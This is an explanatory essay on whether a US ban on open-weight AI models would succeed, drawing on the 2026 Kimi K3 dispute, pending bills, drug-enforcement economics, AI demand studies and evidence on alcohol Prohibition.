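# What the history of gambling and drug prohibition predicts about restricting open-weight AI models

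## What a ban on open weights would restrict, and why it is compared with prohibition

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can download, run and change it. In 2026, officials and lawmakers in the United States considered restricting such models. Some worried about Chinese competition, since the best open-weight models come from China. Others worried that criminals might use the models to break into computers or make biological weapons. Opponents replied that a ban would fail as bans on alcohol, drugs and gambling often did, with the activity moving underground or abroad and only honest people giving it up. The older bans left a good deal of evidence for checking this prediction. How much of that evidence applies to open-weight models depends on what a government would forbid, and to whom.

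### From training to use

A large language model is a very long calculation that turns one piece of text into another, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. To set them during training, the developer feeds in text, compares the model's output with the output it wanted, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Kyt Dotson, in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), likens the weights to dials. The developer stores the finished weights in a file.

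Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, put the weights of its model Kimi K3 online in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a hard drive from an ordinary shop, though running the model takes a cluster of specialised chips. Even so, people can copy K3 just by downloading it, whereas a second bottle of whisky costs about as much to make as the first.

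A closed model's weights stay on the servers of the developer or a partner. The user sends a question and receives an answer. The developer can log the exchange, refuse the request, suspend the account or replace the model overnight.

More parties handle an open-weight model. The developer trains it and releases the weights, websites such as Hugging Face host copies, and users download them and run them on their own machines or on rented ones. Many users also retrain the model and publish the result. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, notes that most of the leading Chinese developers also sell access to versions on their own servers, sometimes for much less than American rivals charge. An American firm that "uses Kimi" may therefore be sending its data to Kimi's developer, Moonshot, paying a cloud company that runs a copy, or running a copy on its own machines, and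 a rule against one of these does not restrict the other two.

Both camps accept that release is irreversible. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, has argued that after release a developer can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. The companies that signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the main public defence of open weights, acknowledge that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

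### Five restrictions under one name

"Ban" has stood for at least five different rules in this debate.

| Restriction | Who must obey | What it forbids | What stays possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban | Developers | Publishing weights, or publishing them without permission | Downloading older models, and models from developers beyond the law's reach |
| Hosting ban | Websites and cloud firms | Storing, offering or running given weights | Getting the file from a foreign site or a friend and running it privately |
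| Use ban | People or firms | Running given weights | Use that nobody detects |
| Procurement ban | Government bodies, sometimes their contractors | Buying or using given models | All other private use |
| Export or import control | Those who trade across a border or with a listed foreign firm | Transfers without a licence | Copying inside each country, and supply through third countries |

Older laws varied in the same way. American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, outlawed making, transporting and selling alcohol, but drinking it remained legal under federal law. Most modern drug laws also punish possession. A rule that lets developers publish a model only after it passes a government test looks more like the licensing of medicines than like either of these.

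An argument against one kind of restriction often does not apply to another. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei opposed barring US businesses from using Chinese models, arguing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". That is a good argument against banning firms from using the models, but not against banning their release, because a release ban would apply before either firms or attackers had the weights.

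### US policy up to the Kimi K3 dispute

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, studied open weights in 2024 and advised the government not to restrict them for the time being. It recommended monitoring instead, so that officials could act if evidence of danger built up. In January 2025 the department issued an export rule that required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The rule exempted published weights, and in May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule entirely.

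In 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, the department also considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to deal with. This harsher measure would in effect have cut US companies off from those laboratories' models.

The idea of a ban returned when Moonshot presented its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026. K3 performed nearly as well as the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Within days there were reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions over distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of the other model's abilities. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science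 office, accused Moonshot of building K3 this way. Masnick doubted the accusation because the Anthropic model that Moonshot had supposedly copied had been available for such a short time.

Washington had been discussing a ban on K3 for a week before Moonshot made the weights available for download on 27 July. After that date, any ban would have had to deal with copies that people had already downloaded.

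Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, shared the industry's open letter on 24 July in what Fortune (2026) described as his first post on X. The letter began with 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI joined after publication, but Anthropic did not sign. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", and to spend public money on computing power and shared training data.

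Companies on every side of the debate have commercial interests, though these don't show whether a ban would work. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Axios noted that developers that do sell such access stand to gain from scrutiny of their open rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that end up protecting the largest firms.

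Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked for tighter controls on chips going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. If a government may block the release of a model that fails, mandatory testing is a release ban for that model. Developers of open weights also have fewer ways to pass, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Amodei answers that tests should settle whether openness adds risk, and that research may yet produce safeguards that still work after the weights are published. He also thinks testing would have to be global, with China taking part, to be effective.

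### What the pending bills would do

No Act of Congress prohibits developers from publishing weights or private individuals from running them, and every bill described below was still a proposal in early December 2026. The executive branch has gone further. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes a "de facto" licensing system for AI models under a framework the administration has not published, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers.

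The most detailed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. That version defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its definition of "deploy" includes making such a model available to others for copying and modification, which covers open release. A developer would have to publish a report on the model, with any assessments of catastrophic risk, before or at deployment. If a company that had offered a model only through its servers later published the weights, that could count as a "substantial modification" and require a new report. Violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. These provisions require disclosure but would still allow a developer who complied to publish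 the weights.

Under the stronger emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The text ties catastrophe to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have played a part in the incident, such as by helping to make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover models that anyone had made by modifying the original's weights.

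Under the July text, the order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. A stranger who downloaded the file a month earlier and works alone does not obviously belong to any of these groups, and no order can remove the file from his drive. The same order against a closed model would shut the product down.

In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one supporter was pressing for a September committee session on the bill. Representative Lori Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte's formal backing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two newer proposals and find it the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards, though all three would let the government block dangerous models.

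Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. For open-weight models, this would be a conditional ban on release.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced their SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) and released a discussion draft on 2 December (Targeted News Service). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, hold models to government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three but also slow, because although the emergency powers would start almost at once, most other measures would start only after 18 months. Its effect on open weights would depend largely on how regulators wrote the standards. A standard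 that counted what users could do after retraining a model would be much harder for an open-weight developer to meet than one that tested the model as shipped.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, though its decisions could be challenged in federal court. The senators had published no text when Stan (2026) relayed the terms from Reuters in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that under this draft the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a court, which would not have to defer to the department's judgement.

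The July dispute and the autumn bills concern different restrictions, a mismatch that has received little attention in the public debate. The dispute was about banning American companies from using Chinese models. The bills mainly cover the release of models above some level of capability or risk, whatever their nationality and whether or not their weights are public. They would be easy to apply to American developers, but Moonshot could keep publishing from Beijing unless the Chinese government restricted it. American restrictions on publishing or sharing a file could also conflict with constitutional protection of speech.

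### The argument from prohibition

Scott Alexander gives the slogan in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*: "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". It adapts an old line of American gun owners. Alexander attributes it to the defenders of open weights and is himself neutral on a ban. Spelled out with as much force as it will bear, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People want the product, and a ban does not remove the wish.
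2. Supply survives. Copies already exist, one more costs almost nothing, and developers in other countries keep publishing new models.
3. Obedience is uneven. A bank with a legal department complies the same week. A fraud ring that already breaks graver laws does not.
4. The ban therefore removes mostly useful activity, including the work of defenders who need strong models to find and fix their own weaknesses, and it leaves most of the harmful activity in place, further out of sight.

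The second step of the argument applies better to model weights than to whisky or heroin. Alcohol smugglers had to transport a heavy product, and police could destroy the barrels, but once weights have been released, nobody has to produce or ship them again.

Several people hold parts of this view, usually without citing the history. The signatories of the industry letter never mention alcohol, drugs or betting, but they argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that restrictions push innovation abroad. Masnick expects limits on open weights to guarantee that "the wider open ecosystem gets built on non-American tools". Michele Catasta, the president of the software company Replit, told Fortune that he feared the precedent a ban would set. Amodei accepts the third step where American businesses are concerned but, unlike the signatories, doubts that wide access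 favours defenders in general. In biology, he fears that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing a defence would take years even if all went well.

The argument involves two mechanisms known in economics and law as substitution and jurisdiction shopping. Substitution occurs when users switch from a restricted good to another good or another version of the same one. For example, K3 users might switch to an older model or a closed service. Jurisdiction shopping occurs when a supplier chooses a country whose law suits its business while still serving customers elsewhere.

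Someone who favours restriction can accept nearly all of this and still reject the conclusion. Theft continues despite laws against it, but few people infer that those laws do nothing. A ban raises a product's price and makes buying it more troublesome and risky, so some buyers drop out. How many depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount used when the price rises by one per cent. If the elasticity is −0.5 at every price, doubling the price cuts use by about 29 per cent. On that view, people who repeat the slogan mistake a ban's failure to end a practice for a failure to reduce it. Delay may also be valuable. Alexander puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. If a ban widened that gap, defenders would have longer to repair the flaws that closed models had found, even if every attacker eventually got the same ability.

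One weakness of this reply is that an average can hide which users stopped. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 firms and 10 criminals use a model, and a ban drives off 950 of the firms and 2 of the criminals. The total number of users falls by 94 per cent and the number of criminal users by 20 per cent, while criminals' share of users rises from 1 per cent to about 14 per cent. Supporters of the ban could cite these results as a success, and opponents could cite them as a failure.

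### Four tests of failure

"Prohibition failed" can mean that a ban failed any of four tests. The historical record differs from test to test, so the claim is too vague to base a prediction on.

Total use is how much of the activity remains, including what has moved underground or abroad. Most people have this measure in mind, but it is hard to observe in illegal markets.

It matters who keeps using what was banned, because the people a ban discourages most easily may not be the people it was meant to stop. In the example above, this is the test the ban does badly on.

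Each use can become more harmful even as total use falls. A drinker who switches from a brewery's beer to bootleg spirits takes a larger risk with each glass. The AI equivalent would be a user who switches from a hosting company that screens for abuse to a private copy of a model with the safeguards removed.

Side effects are everything else the ban causes: the expense of enforcement, the loss of lawful benefits, and the profits that go to criminals or, if Sacks is right, to the largest closed-model firms.

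A line of arithmetic connects them. If group i uses the product n_i times and each use does harm h_i on average, the total burden under a ban is

H = Σ n_i h_i + S,

where S stands for the side costs. A ban lowers the burden if this sum comes out smaller than it would have been without one. Total use is the sum of the n_i, and it can fall a long way while H hardly moves, if nearly all the fall comes from groups whose h_i was close to zero.

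Which test should weigh most depends on the kind of harm. AI-assisted break-ins are numerous and mostly limited in damage, so a ban that removed a third of the attackers might remove about a third of the loss. But a single competent attacker could be enough to cause a pandemic, so a large fall in total use would do little to reduce that risk unless it included the few people who would try. Alexander observes that the median non-state biological attack has killed nobody, but those attackers had no such AI model to help them.

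## How enforcement changes the cost of supplying and using a banned product

A ban lowers the total burden only if it changes what suppliers and users do. Economists who study drug markets argue that police and courts raise the price of a banned product but seldom stop the trade outright. The fall in use therefore depends on how much a given amount of enforcement adds to the price and on the price elasticity of demand.

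### Why dealers charge for risk

Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman set out the supply side of this account in *Risks and Prices* (1986). *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) restates the argument and compares it with what happened over the next 25 years.

Dealers sell drugs for money, and most could earn at least something elsewhere, so they need higher pay to risk prison, robbery or death. Deep-sea divers earn more than builders who do similar jobs on land for the same reason. Competition stops any one dealer from charging much above his costs, but every dealer runs these risks, so the market price includes compensation for them. Buyers also pay for seized drugs. If police seized a third of all drugs year after year, traffickers would ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram they expected to sell, and buyers would pay for the extra half-kilogram. Enforcement therefore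 works much like a tax on the drug, except that the government receives no revenue.

For cocaine this tax was very large. Caulkins and Reuter estimated that in 1990, compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 per cent of the retail price, compensation for the risk of violence 33 per cent, and seized drugs and assets 8 to 11 per cent. The drug itself, at its wholesale price in Colombia, made up about 1 per cent. A courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, whereas the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the same trip. Illegality also makes ordinary work inefficient. Dealers dilute and package cocaine by hand because a machine, though cheaper, would be hard to move and easy for police to notice.

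The largest item in that list is danger from other criminals. The figure comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when the cocaine market was near its peak, so it may be too high for other times and places. Dealers face this danger because they trade outside the law, regardless of how many the police arrest. Part of the tax therefore comes from the ban itself, and the rest depends on the amount of policing.

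The effect of enforcement also depends on where in the supply chain police apply it. Caulkins and Reuter use the example of heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street. Suppose better border control raises the import price by half. If later dealers only pass on the extra $25,000, the street price rises by 5 per cent. If their own costs grow with the value of what they handle, because valuable stock attracts more theft, the street price rises by 50 per cent. Price data from the 1980s and early 1990s fit the second pattern better, but the data are weak, and Caulkins and Reuter leave the question open.

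### From enforcement to use

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, turned the argument into a formula. Suppose a legal firm could make and deliver one unit of a drug at a cost of c. An illegal supplier spends a further A on avoiding the police, which includes the cost of working in small hidden premises and of doing business without enforceable contracts. With probability p the police catch him, and he then loses the goods and suffers a punishment equivalent to a fine of F per unit. He has to recover all this from the units that get through, so his expected cost per unit sold is

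u = (c + A + pF) / (1 − p).

If θ stands for the odds of capture, p/(1 − p), the same cost is

u = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF.

Competition pushes the price P down to the lowest u that a supplier can reach by choosing A. This price has four parts: the legal cost c, the avoidance cost A, the value of confiscated goods θ(c + A), and the expected punishment θF.

Suppose c is $10, A is $20, F is $100 and the chance of capture is 20 per cent, which makes the odds 0.25. The price is then $10 + $20 + $7.50 + $25 = $62.50, more than six times what the drug would cost if it were legal.

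More enforcement, E, raises the odds of capture. The supplier responds by spending a different amount on avoidance, but he had already chosen the cheapest level, so a small adjustment barely changes his costs. The rise in price is therefore just the rise in θ multiplied by what he stands to lose, c + A + F. In percentage terms,

percentage rise in price per one per cent more enforcement = ε_θ × λ,

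where ε_θ is the percentage rise in the odds of capture when enforcement rises by one per cent, and λ = θ(c + A + F)/P measures how heavily the price depends on those odds. In the invented example λ is 0.52. If one per cent more enforcement raises the odds by half a per cent, it raises the price by 0.26 per cent.

The last step brings in the buyers:

enforcement elasticity = price elasticity of demand × percentage rise in price per one per cent more enforcement.

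With a demand elasticity of −0.5, the enforcement elasticity in the example is −0.13, so police would have to increase their effort by nearly 8 per cent to reduce use by 1 per cent. Enforcement elasticity can be low because extra police work catches few extra dealers, because the risk of capture accounts for little of the price, or because buyers keep buying when the price goes up.

Governments can also target users directly. Becker and colleagues add a term T, for inconvenience and punishment, to the market price and call the sum the full price. A broader definition is useful for AI because it can include everything a user gives up or risks, such as money, effort, lower quality and expected punishment. The full price can rise while the market price stays the same or falls. For instance, if fear of arrest drives customers away, dealers may have to charge less.

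### Why a crackdown can enlarge the trade

Suppose users buy 1,000 grams of a drug at $100 a gram, and tougher enforcement raises the price by 10 per cent. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, use falls by 5 per cent, to 950 grams, but the illegal trade's revenue rises by 4.5 per cent, from $100,000 to $104,500.

In a competitive market, that extra money goes to suppliers' costs, including more couriers, more concealment and more people willing to risk prison. If the elasticity had been −1.5, users would have bought only 850 grams and spent $93,500, and the trade would have shrunk along with use.

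This is why Becker and colleagues regard enforcement against a good with inelastic demand (an elasticity between 0 and −1) as so expensive. In the example with −0.5, users give up 50 grams that they valued at a little over $100 each, and the trade uses up an extra $4,500. The total loss is about $195 per gram given up. Unless a gram does at least that much harm to people other than its user, the crackdown makes society worse off, even if policing is free. Under their condition, a small crackdown benefits society only if the harm to others from one more unit exceeds P/|ε|, the price divided by the size of the elasticity, which is twice the price at −0.5. Policing also costs money, and that cost grows faster with inelastic demand because there are nearly as many dealers left to catch and punish.

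A tax on legal sales avoids most of this waste. A tax of $10 a gram would also raise the price to $110 and cut use to 950 grams, but $9,500 of what buyers spent would go to the treasury, and production would take fewer resources than before. Becker and colleagues argue that the government can keep most producers from going underground to avoid a high tax by directing its police only at untaxed sellers. If the tax is slightly smaller than the extra cost of operating illegally, legal firms can undersell smugglers, and few people smuggle. Under their assumptions, the best tax would reduce drug use by more than the best ban. One assumption is that legalisation would not itself make people want the drug more, but they acknowledge that the evidence on this is unclear.

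### How much users and prices respond

This argument depends heavily on the elasticity of demand, which nobody knows well. Becker and colleagues took about −0.5 as the central estimate for illegal drugs. *Can Price Get the Monkey Off Our Back?* (Gallet, 2014) analysed 462 published estimates and found that they vary by drug and by whether a study measures the short or the long run. Demand for marijuana was the least sensitive to price. *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs* (Payne, Manning and colleagues, 2020) added newer work and took the median estimate from each of 35 studies. These medians averaged about −0.9, with −0.94 for heroin, −0.84 for cocaine, −0.79 for marijuana and −1.08 for amphetamines. Single studies ranged from −2.44 to an implausible +0.51. Several of the largest responses come from experiments in which drug users said what they would buy at hypothetical prices.

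Payne and colleagues report Gallet's overall figure as only −0.33 and attribute the difference between the reviews to what each one counted. About half of Gallet's studies measured participation, meaning whether a person uses the drug at all, which usually responds less to price. The 2020 review included only studies of how much users consume. For most drug harms the total amount consumed matters more, since heavy users buy most of the supply. For a harm that a single person can cause, participation matters more, so the smaller figure is the relevant one.

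The case for enforcement also depends on whether the price elasticity of demand is −0.5 or −0.9. At −0.9, the newer average, a 10 per cent rise in price leaves total spending almost unchanged, which greatly weakens the claim that drug enforcement enriches the drug trade. The harm needed to justify a crackdown falls from twice the price at −0.5 to about 1.1 times the price at −0.9.

The other half of the formula, the effect of enforcement on price, is harder to measure because many other things affect drug prices. *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders* (Kuziemko and Levitt, 2004) is one of the more careful attempts. The number of people in American prisons whose most serious offence was a drug crime rose from about 24,000 in 1980 to nearly 400,000 in 2000. Kuziemko and Levitt compared the cocaine prices federal agents paid in undercover purchases with two measures of enforcement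 in each state: drug arrests per resident, and the share of drug arrests that led to prison. They controlled for permanent differences between states and for nationwide changes in each year.

One study compared cocaine prices across states and years and found that an additional 280 drug arrests a year per 100,000 residents were associated with prices 12 to 22 per cent higher. The share of arrests leading to prison had no clear effect. Combining the two results, the study estimated that the increase in punishment between 1985 and 1996 raised cocaine prices by 5 to 15 per cent. If the price elasticity of demand was −1, consumption would have fallen by a similar percentage. According to the study, the increase in punishment was unlikely to have been worth the cost of the prisons.

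Their averages allow a rough estimate of the enforcement elasticity. Between 1985 and 1996 arrests per resident rose by about 30 per cent, and the share leading to prison more than doubled, so prison commitments per resident roughly tripled. If tripling imprisonment raised the price by 5 to 15 per cent, one per cent more imprisonment raised it by about 0.04 to 0.13 per cent. Multiplying by a demand elasticity of −0.9 gives an enforcement elasticity between about −0.04 and −0.11, so doubling the rate of imprisonment would cut cocaine use by 3 to 8 per cent. The estimate may be too high, because arrests rise when there is more drug dealing as well as when police try harder. If growing demand pushed up both arrests and prices, the true effect of enforcement was even smaller.

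Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet the national price, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell by three-quarters. Smugglers and retailers may have become more efficient, as Kuziemko and Levitt suggest, and prices might have fallen further if imprisonment had not increased. Violence may also have declined, and with it the premium dealers charged for the risk of it. *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?*, by Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor, offers a model in which locking up dealers could make drugs cheaper, because a violent dealer raises costs for everyone around him and removing him lowers them.

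Research on particular police tactics is no more encouraging. Payne and colleagues reviewed work on crackdowns, raids, undercover operations, intensive policing and seizures, and found too little evidence to link any of them to a smaller local drug market. On seizures, they cited a 2014 paper by Harold Pollack and Peter Reuter.

Caulkins and Reuter conclude that illegality with modest enforcement keeps prices far above the legal level, and that tougher enforcement in an established market adds little. They therefore reject the common reading of this record as proof that prohibition does nothing. A small market may also be easier to contain than a large one, since a fixed police force can give each dealer more attention. If a market grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk to each dealer halves. In most models, the market tips towards mass use early, perhaps at a tenth or a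 fifth of its eventual size. Caulkins and Reuter concede that this is hard to test, because a market that police prevented leaves little evidence.

### The same model with a free product

Almost everything in the formula for drug prices depends on a seller who has to be paid. A dealer who faces a greater risk of prison raises his price. People who share open-weight models usually give them away, so if their risk increases, they can only accept it or stop sharing.

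This weakens some of the usual arguments against prohibition. Drug users in the example spent 4.5 per cent more, but a 4.5 per cent increase on zero spending is still zero. There is little revenue to attract replacements for people in prison, to pay bribes or to fight over. Volunteers may also be easier to frighten than dealers, because nobody pays them to take risks. But very few volunteers are enough to maintain supply. If police removed nine out of ten cocaine dealers, the rest could not quickly serve all the customers, whereas one surviving copy of a file can supply everyone who finds it.

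Drug economics applies more to running large models for paying customers than to sharing the weights. A company that runs open models on its own machines and charges for the answers has costs that enforcement can raise. If it defied a hosting ban, it would want to be paid for the risk. Its equipment would also be a liability, as a packaging machine would be for a cocaine producer. A cluster large enough to run Kimi K3 is expensive and hard to hide, and it loses money whenever it stands idle.

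For everyone else, a ban has to work through the rest of the full price. A user of banned weights pays

full price = m + s + q + πL,

where m is the money spent on hardware or hosting, s is the effort of finding the file, checking that it is genuine and getting it to run, q is the value lost because the available version is worse than the one the user would otherwise have had, and πL is the chance of punishment times its cost. The restrictions compared earlier act on different terms. A hosting ban raises m and s. A release ban raises q, because users have to make do with older models or with those that foreign developers still publish. A use ban raises πL.

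The threat of punishment deters some users much more than others. In an invented example, a firm would save $200,000 a year by using banned weights instead of the best legal alternative. Because it has auditors, contracts and employees who might report it, its chance of being caught in a given year is 2 per cent, and the penalty would be $20 million. The expected penalty is $400,000 a year, twice the saving, so the firm stops. A private user running the same weights at home has a 0.01 per cent chance of being caught each year and would be fined $10,000. His expected penalty is $1 a year, so he carries on.

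To stop private users as well, a government would have to catch more of them or raise the fine. Suppose the weights are worth $50 a year to each user. At the same fine, the chance of being caught would have to rise fiftyfold, to 0.5 per cent. With a million users, that means 5,000 cases a year, compared with 20 for catching 2 per cent of a thousand firms. Alternatively, the fine could rise to $500,000, but most people cannot pay that. Becker and colleagues note the same problem with drug sellers: those who can't pay a large fine have to go to prison or suffer some other costly punishment. A law that imprisoned people for running a file at home would be severe, and juries and prosecutors might be reluctant to apply it.

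The example assumes that both users weigh gains against expected losses. But firms often obey a law because their lawyers tell them to, without doing this calculation, and many individuals obey laws that nobody enforces. Both tendencies make a ban more effective than the example suggests. However, the fraud ring in the argument from prohibition adds very little to its total risk by using a banned model.

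### How buyers of AI respond to price

Several recent studies measure how the use of AI models varies with their price. Most use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of open and closed models. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. The studies' results differ widely, mainly because they measure different things.

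*State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens, compares each model's price with its use. A 10 per cent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. This comparison mixes the effect of price with the effect of quality, because expensive models tend to be better and people choose them for that reason. The result should therefore not be read as a price elasticity of −0.05 to −0.07, which would make developers far less sensitive to price than heroin users.

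*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) measures how use responds to price with quality held nearly constant, by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model, often at very different prices that change from day to day. When one host raised its price for a model by 10 per cent, its traffic for that model fell by slightly more than 10 per cent, an elasticity just beyond −1. Some of those customers presumably moved to another host of the same model, so total use would fall by less if every host raised its price at once. Hosts may also change their prices because demand has changed, a problem that Demirer and colleagues reduced but could not remove. The elasticity of AI use as a whole remains unknown.

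Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87 to 90 per cent less than closed models with the same scores on standard tests, yet accounted for well under half of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that closed models had an average share of 80 per cent, at about six times the price. The tests may miss differences in quality, or buyers may care about reputation, privacy and support. In either case, price is a small part of what most of these buyers consider. A ban on open weights would affect them little, because they already pay more for closed models. For the minority who use open models, switching to an equally capable closed one could multiply the bill by eight to ten.

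The same buyers also care a great deal about quality. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed model versions on OpenRouter week by week until October 2026. A leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 per cent within a year, although its weights had not changed. Rivals' newer versions accounted for about four fifths of the loss, and price competition for almost none. This suggests that a release ban that kept newer open models from appearing could raise the full price substantially through q alone.

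The size of this effect would depend on the task. In programming, a leading version's share of use halved in about nine weeks. In role-play this took seven months, and in translation the share did not decline. A scammer who wants fluent letters in a foreign language could probably manage with an old model, while someone looking for unknown software flaws would want a newer one sooner.

None of these figures can be used in the enforcement formula to predict the effect of a ban. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of the market for running models. Zhang and colleagues point out that its customers are unusually ready to switch, and that its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and the developers' own consumer apps. The data also leave out people who run downloaded weights on their own machines, and a ban would be hardest to enforce against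 them.

A legal risk also affects use differently from a price per token. The firm in the example faces the same expected penalty of $400,000 whether it processes a thousand tokens or a billion, so the penalty mainly affects whether it uses the weights at all, rather than how much it uses them. The comparable figure for drugs is the elasticity of participation, which measures how price affects whether people use a drug at all. The OpenRouter studies do not estimate one for AI. Their data also do not record what buyers intend to do with a model, so they cannot show whether people who would misuse it are more or less sensitive to its cost than other users.

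## How far past bans reduced drinking, drug use and gambling

Studies of prices predict that a ban will reduce use without ending it. Researchers have compared use or production before and after four well-documented events: the start of Prohibition in the United States, the government's removal of slot machines in Norway, a sudden heroin shortage in Australia, and the Taliban's ban on opium poppies in Afghanistan. Most estimates show a fall, but the falls range from about 10% to more than 90%, and some lasted much longer than others.

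### American Prohibition, 1920–33

Nobody recorded how much Americans drank during Prohibition, because there were few legal sales to count. Economists have inferred it from the effects of drinking, such as deaths from cirrhosis, admissions to mental hospitals and arrests for drunkenness. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* estimates from such figures that drinking first fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent over the next several years. Immediately after repeal, Americans drank about as much as they had in the last years of the ban.

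Drinking did not jump after repeal, which could mean that by 1933 the ban was no longer holding it down. But repeal came during the Depression, when people had little money to spend on alcohol, and some may have lost the habit. According to Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work*, drinking stayed fairly low and did not return to the level of the early 1900s until the 1960s and 1970s. The essay adds that a severe recession in 1920 and 1921 could also explain the early fall and rebound, because people could not afford illegal liquor until the economy recovered.

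*Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that the fall in US cirrhosis deaths came mostly before national Prohibition began in 1920. Cirrhosis killed an average of 7.3 Americans per 100,000 each year during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years between 1900 and 1997. But the death rate began to fall in 1908, fell faster from about 1916, had almost reached its low point by 1919, and stopped falling in 1920. Earlier writers had compared a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925 and credited Prohibition with cutting these deaths by almost half.

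State bans probably do not explain the earlier decline. Thirty-one states had prohibition laws by 1918, but just over half of Americans lived in the other states, and many of the laws were weak. Alabama, for example, still let a citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. The steepest falls in cirrhosis came in states without such laws, including New York and Pennsylvania. Congress closed the distilleries in 1917 and the breweries in 1918, which may have contributed to the decline, although Congress provided no money for enforcement. The war and the influenza epidemic also killed people who might otherwise have died of cirrhosis, and the fall in immigration changed the age structure of the population.

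Dills and Miron tried to separate these influences by modelling each state's cirrhosis rate from the previous year's rate, state and national prohibition, alcohol taxes, income, and the age and sex of the population. They also included the British cirrhosis rate as a rough measure of changing attitudes to drink, since Britain had a temperance movement but no prohibition. They concluded that the national ban reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 per cent. The average estimate across all versions of the model was a 12.6 per cent reduction, but individual estimates ranged from a 31 per cent reduction to a 21 per cent increase.

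This conflicts with Miron and Zwiebel less than it appears to. Dills and Miron estimate that a 1 per cent fall in drinking reduces cirrhosis deaths by only 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. If that relationship also holds for large changes, a 10 to 20 per cent fall in deaths corresponds to a fall in drinking of about 14 to 43 per cent. Miron and Zwiebel's figure for the later years of Prohibition, a fall of 30 to 40 per cent, is within this range. They compare drinking with its level before Prohibition, so their figure may also include some of the decline that was already under way.

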